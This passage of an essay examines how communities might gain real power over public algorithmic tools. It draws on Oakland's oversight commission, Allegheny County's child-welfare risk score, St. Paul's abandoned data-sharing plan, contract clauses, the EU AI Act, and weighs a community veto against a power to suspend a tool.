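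The commission, which has nine volunteers and no full-time staff, has also struggled to do its job. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's office had broken the law by withholding documents the commission had requested. All four conditions were in place by then. They did not ensure that the commission could see the files, but they did make it possible to sue. A parent unhappy with the answers at one of Allegheny's community meetings would have had no such rule to cite.

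Oakland is a good example of stronger rules. However, Pandey and Saxena do not name any purchase that the commission's review stopped or changed, so they leave open whether the rules led to different decisions.

### Could anything refute the legibility trap?

Pandey and Saxena defend using only three American cases by saying that they picked cases that differ from one another and that the same pattern appears in all three. This is a legitimate way to explore how something works, but researchers who choose their own cases cannot tell how common the pattern is. Their method also requires one document per case from the community itself, to compare with the official ones, and the published list has none for Allegheny. They take the missing objection about poverty from workshops that Brown and colleagues ran in 2018, two years after the launch, so those workshops are not evidence that anyone raised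 the objection at the county's early meetings.

A deeper problem is that the theory can explain almost any result. If an objection is missing from the record, the explanation is that the agency filtered it out. If the objection is recorded but the council votes it down, the council reduced it to a preference. If campaigners win a law with an exception, the trap has moved into the law, and if the police then break that law, the trap has moved again. Each explanation may be accurate, but if all of them are allowed, little could count as evidence against the theory.

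Pandey and Saxena say their argument would be refuted by a single case in which a well-designed co-design method gave a community genuine accountability over a deployed public AI system, without legal authority from outside. They found none in the literature they reviewed. Allegheny's call screeners do not qualify, because their doubts helped to remove a model but they could not hold the county accountable. The food charity in Pittsburgh does not qualify either, because it is not a public body and tests of its algorithm used old data. The standard is rather hard to meet, because "genuine" is open to argument and a tool that participants stop before deployment would not count.

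A simpler explanation for the lack of a counterexample is that agencies rarely give up power, however they keep their records. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing agencies that have the same legal powers, some of which publish every objection word for word while others publish only themes. If the agencies that publish every objection changed their tools no more often than the others, the wording of records would not be the main obstacle.

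### What a union has and a group of parents lacks

Pandey and Saxena cite the Scandinavian UTOPIA project, in which researchers and graphic workers' unions designed computer tools for newspaper production, as an example of real influence. They write that the project led to a legal agreement that the unions had the authority to back. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) add in *Participatory AI* that Scandinavian workers who had influence over new technology resisted it less, so employers also had something to gain.

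A union has power however well a workshop goes, because it exists before the first session and after the last one, it can pay for its own experts, and its members can refuse to work. Parents under investigation have almost none of this. They cannot strike, many want nobody to know about the investigation, and most leave the group as soon as their case closes. An organisation of parents, like the one that helped Stapleton and colleagues recruit, can at least provide some continuity. Caseworkers often have a union, which could bargain over how a score affects them, for example by demanding that nobody be disciplined merely for overriding one. But the union would represent caseworkers, and a rule that protects them from blame might not help the parents they investigate.

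### How St. Paul's parents stopped a plan

In 2018 St. Paul, Minnesota, agreed with the surrounding Ramsey County and two school districts to share data about children. They planned to send it to a research organisation, which would look for factors that predict involvement with the juvenile courts, so that local agencies could step in early. CBS News quotes the mayor, Melvin Carter, defending the idea on the grounds that the city could already predict "with an alarming degree of accuracy", from race and postcode, which children were most at risk of falling through the cracks.

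The governments held a public event before they approved the data-sharing agreement. Anne Barry, the region's public health director, admits in Star Tribune's *St. Paul area leaders nix data-sharing agreement* (2019) that one could not see the relationship between what people had said there and what the agreement contained.

Opponents then formed the Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm, which said in a press release (2019) that it involved more than 20 organisations and 35 other residents. Marika Pfefferkorn, one of the founders, recalls in Daily Mining Gazette's *Activist speaks about success in fighting algorithm* (2019) that when members questioned elected officials, they found that the officials did not fully understand the programme either. The coalition therefore held summits to teach people about the agreement and predictive analytics.

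Carter paused the project to hear from more people. Barry, who ran the official listening sessions, came to agree with the critics and planned to recommend dropping the project's data side, according to the Star Tribune's *Ramsey County's big data plans come under fire as profiling*. On January 28, 2019, the leaders of the city, the county and the St. Paul schools announced that they were dissolving the agreement, which had never begun to operate.

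The coalition had no legal veto or other authority before the governments acted. This is some evidence against Pandey and Saxena's advice that authority must exist outside the agency before participation begins, but it does not meet their test for refuting the theory, because the coalition was fighting a plan rather than co-designing a tool. The case also shows that a refusal can succeed without any of Oakland's four conditions.

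Opponents in St. Paul had several advantages. Nobody yet depended on the system. The plan needed the support of several governments, whose elected leaders could lose votes over it. It concerned schoolchildren in general, so parents could object in public without revealing that they had been investigated. One community group also recalls, in the Bush Foundation's *Oyate Hotanin*, that being one of three chairs gave it access to city and county leaders while it worked to dissolve the agreement. In Detroit, by contrast, the police had been using the technology for three years when the council voted, and crime victims were an obvious group to support keeping it.

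Organised opposition can stop a plan more easily than it can shape one. The coalition had also asked for communities to be formal partners in whatever came next, and for investment in help for families. The leaders promised a series of engagement events, but some parents doubted that anyone would listen to them there. The disparities that had prompted the plan remained.

### Writing participation into contracts and laws

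A contract can give participants some power without a protest, if the agency writes it in time. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on public space in Montréal, proposes clauses on disclosure, auditors' access, data use and updates, and one under which a system's permission expires unless the city commissions it again. The expiry clause is probably the most useful to participants, because the agency has to justify the tool again every few years, whereas otherwise participants have to persuade it to switch off a tool that staff have grown used to. The supplier, which wants the renewal, also has a reason to take complaints seriously. However, such a clause binds the agency and the supplier only towards each other, so parents would still depend on the agency to enforce it.

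Allegheny's timetable shows when participants could have been involved. The county asked for proposals in 2014, under a title that already included "predictive analytics", and chose a research team that autumn. It did not settle on scoring calls to the hotline until mid-2015. Pandey and Saxena describe the contract as settling the matter, but for several months the county had a team and had not decided what the team would build. Parents could not have prevented predictive analytics at that point, but they could have argued about what to predict, and for whom.

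A contract can also guarantee funding for participants. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services puts the cost of developing the first version at $1,185,424, with $780,000 for design and technology and the rest for two evaluations. (Stapleton and colleagues give a figure of more than $1 million for the developers, which seems to include the evaluators.) The department's breakdown includes no money for participants or for an expert working on their behalf. Five per cent of the total, about $59,000, would have paid for a part-time analyst who answered to a parents' group. Oakland's volunteers could also have benefited from such an analyst.

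Laws can apply to every agency at once. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed some version of Oakland's rules, and civil liberties groups circulate a model text. These laws concern surveillance technology, though, and it is doubtful that most would cover a risk score in a child welfare office.

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of tool but requires less participation. Under Article 26, employers must inform workers and their representatives before subjecting the workers to a high-risk system. Organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or support decisions about people must tell those people. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups in that assessment where appropriate, but the articles do not oblige anyone to consult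 them. A caseworker who uses a tool that scores families may not be entitled to notice of it, because she is not subject to it herself. National labour law can require more. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk uses of this kind to December 2027.

A duty to tell people about a system is on the third rung of Arnstein's ladder, informing. It is still useful, because parents in St. Paul could organise only once they knew about the plan.

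### The case against a veto

The simplest way to give participants real power would be to let a body of affected people veto a tool, though there are serious arguments against this.

A few unelected people would hold the veto, and even a panel drawn at random could vote against the view of most people affected. Suppose 60% of the parents whom a county investigates would accept a score, and the county draws 15 of them at random to vote on it. A majority of the 15 would reject the score about 21% of the time. Requiring ten votes to block would reduce that to about 3%, but if 60% of parents opposed the score, the ten-vote rule would fail to block it about six times in ten. Real panels are also not random, since they consist of people who answered an invitation.

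Some of the people with the most at stake would not be among the participants. Children, for example, took no part in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops, and a child in danger at home may need an investigation that the parent does not want.

The most important objection to a veto is that it blocks only the new tool, while existing practice, which nobody gets to vote on, also does harm. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill made this argument in their 2017 ethics review for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. They pointed out that the screeners deciding which families to investigate were already making mistakes, stigmatising people and treating Black and White families differently. They argued that the tool should be judged by whether it would do better, and found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument available.

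According to the county's figures, screeners under the earlier practice sent 48% of the lowest-risk cases for investigation, and only 1% of those led to a child's removal within two years. They also closed the reports on one in four of the children whom the model would have sent for investigation. A veto in 2016 would have left both patterns in place. These figures rely on the model's own idea of risk and measure need by removals, so they are somewhat biased in the model's favor. Even so, the earlier practice led to a great many investigations that found nothing, which are harmful by anyone's standard.

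### Replies, and a weaker power

Defenders of a veto can answer that elected officials often do not decide either. Detroit's police signed their contract without the council, and St. Paul's politicians approved a plan they did not fully understand. If 15 parents do not decide, then in practice an unelected department head and a supplier may. Children are absent from both the department's meetings and the parents' meetings. A panel could reserve seats for adults who grew up in care and for lawyers who represent children, and would then probably hear more about children's interests than the department does now.

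The argument about existing harm is harder to answer, but it proves less than Dare and Gambrill suggest. They compared the tool with the screening of the time. A parent might compare it with more screeners, or with cash for families, and the tool's accuracy does not settle which option is better. Better results can also be disputed. A Stanford University evaluation found that the tool reduced the gap between Black and White children in the share of cases that the county opened, partly because the county opened more cases on White children. Whether that is progress depends on whether those families needed the attention, and they may disagree with the county about that.

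Dare and Gambrill also made their approval conditional on the county training its staff, continuing to monitor the tool, offering help that works and providing enough money. Nobody outside the county had the power to enforce these conditions. An outside body that could suspend the tool would make them easier to enforce, and even supporters of the tool could accept that argument for outside power.

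The power to suspend a tool is weaker than a veto and avoids most of the objections to one. An independent panel could halt a tool for six months, or delay its launch. The agency would have to answer the panel's reasons in public, with evidence that decisions are better with the tool than without it. The elected council would then vote, and if it did not vote in time, the tool would stay off. An unlucky draw of fifteen panelists could therefore set the county back half a year but could not decide the matter permanently. If a delay might endanger children, the council could vote sooner. The panel should also be able to demand the same evidence about unaided screening, so that the agency has to justify the old way of deciding too.
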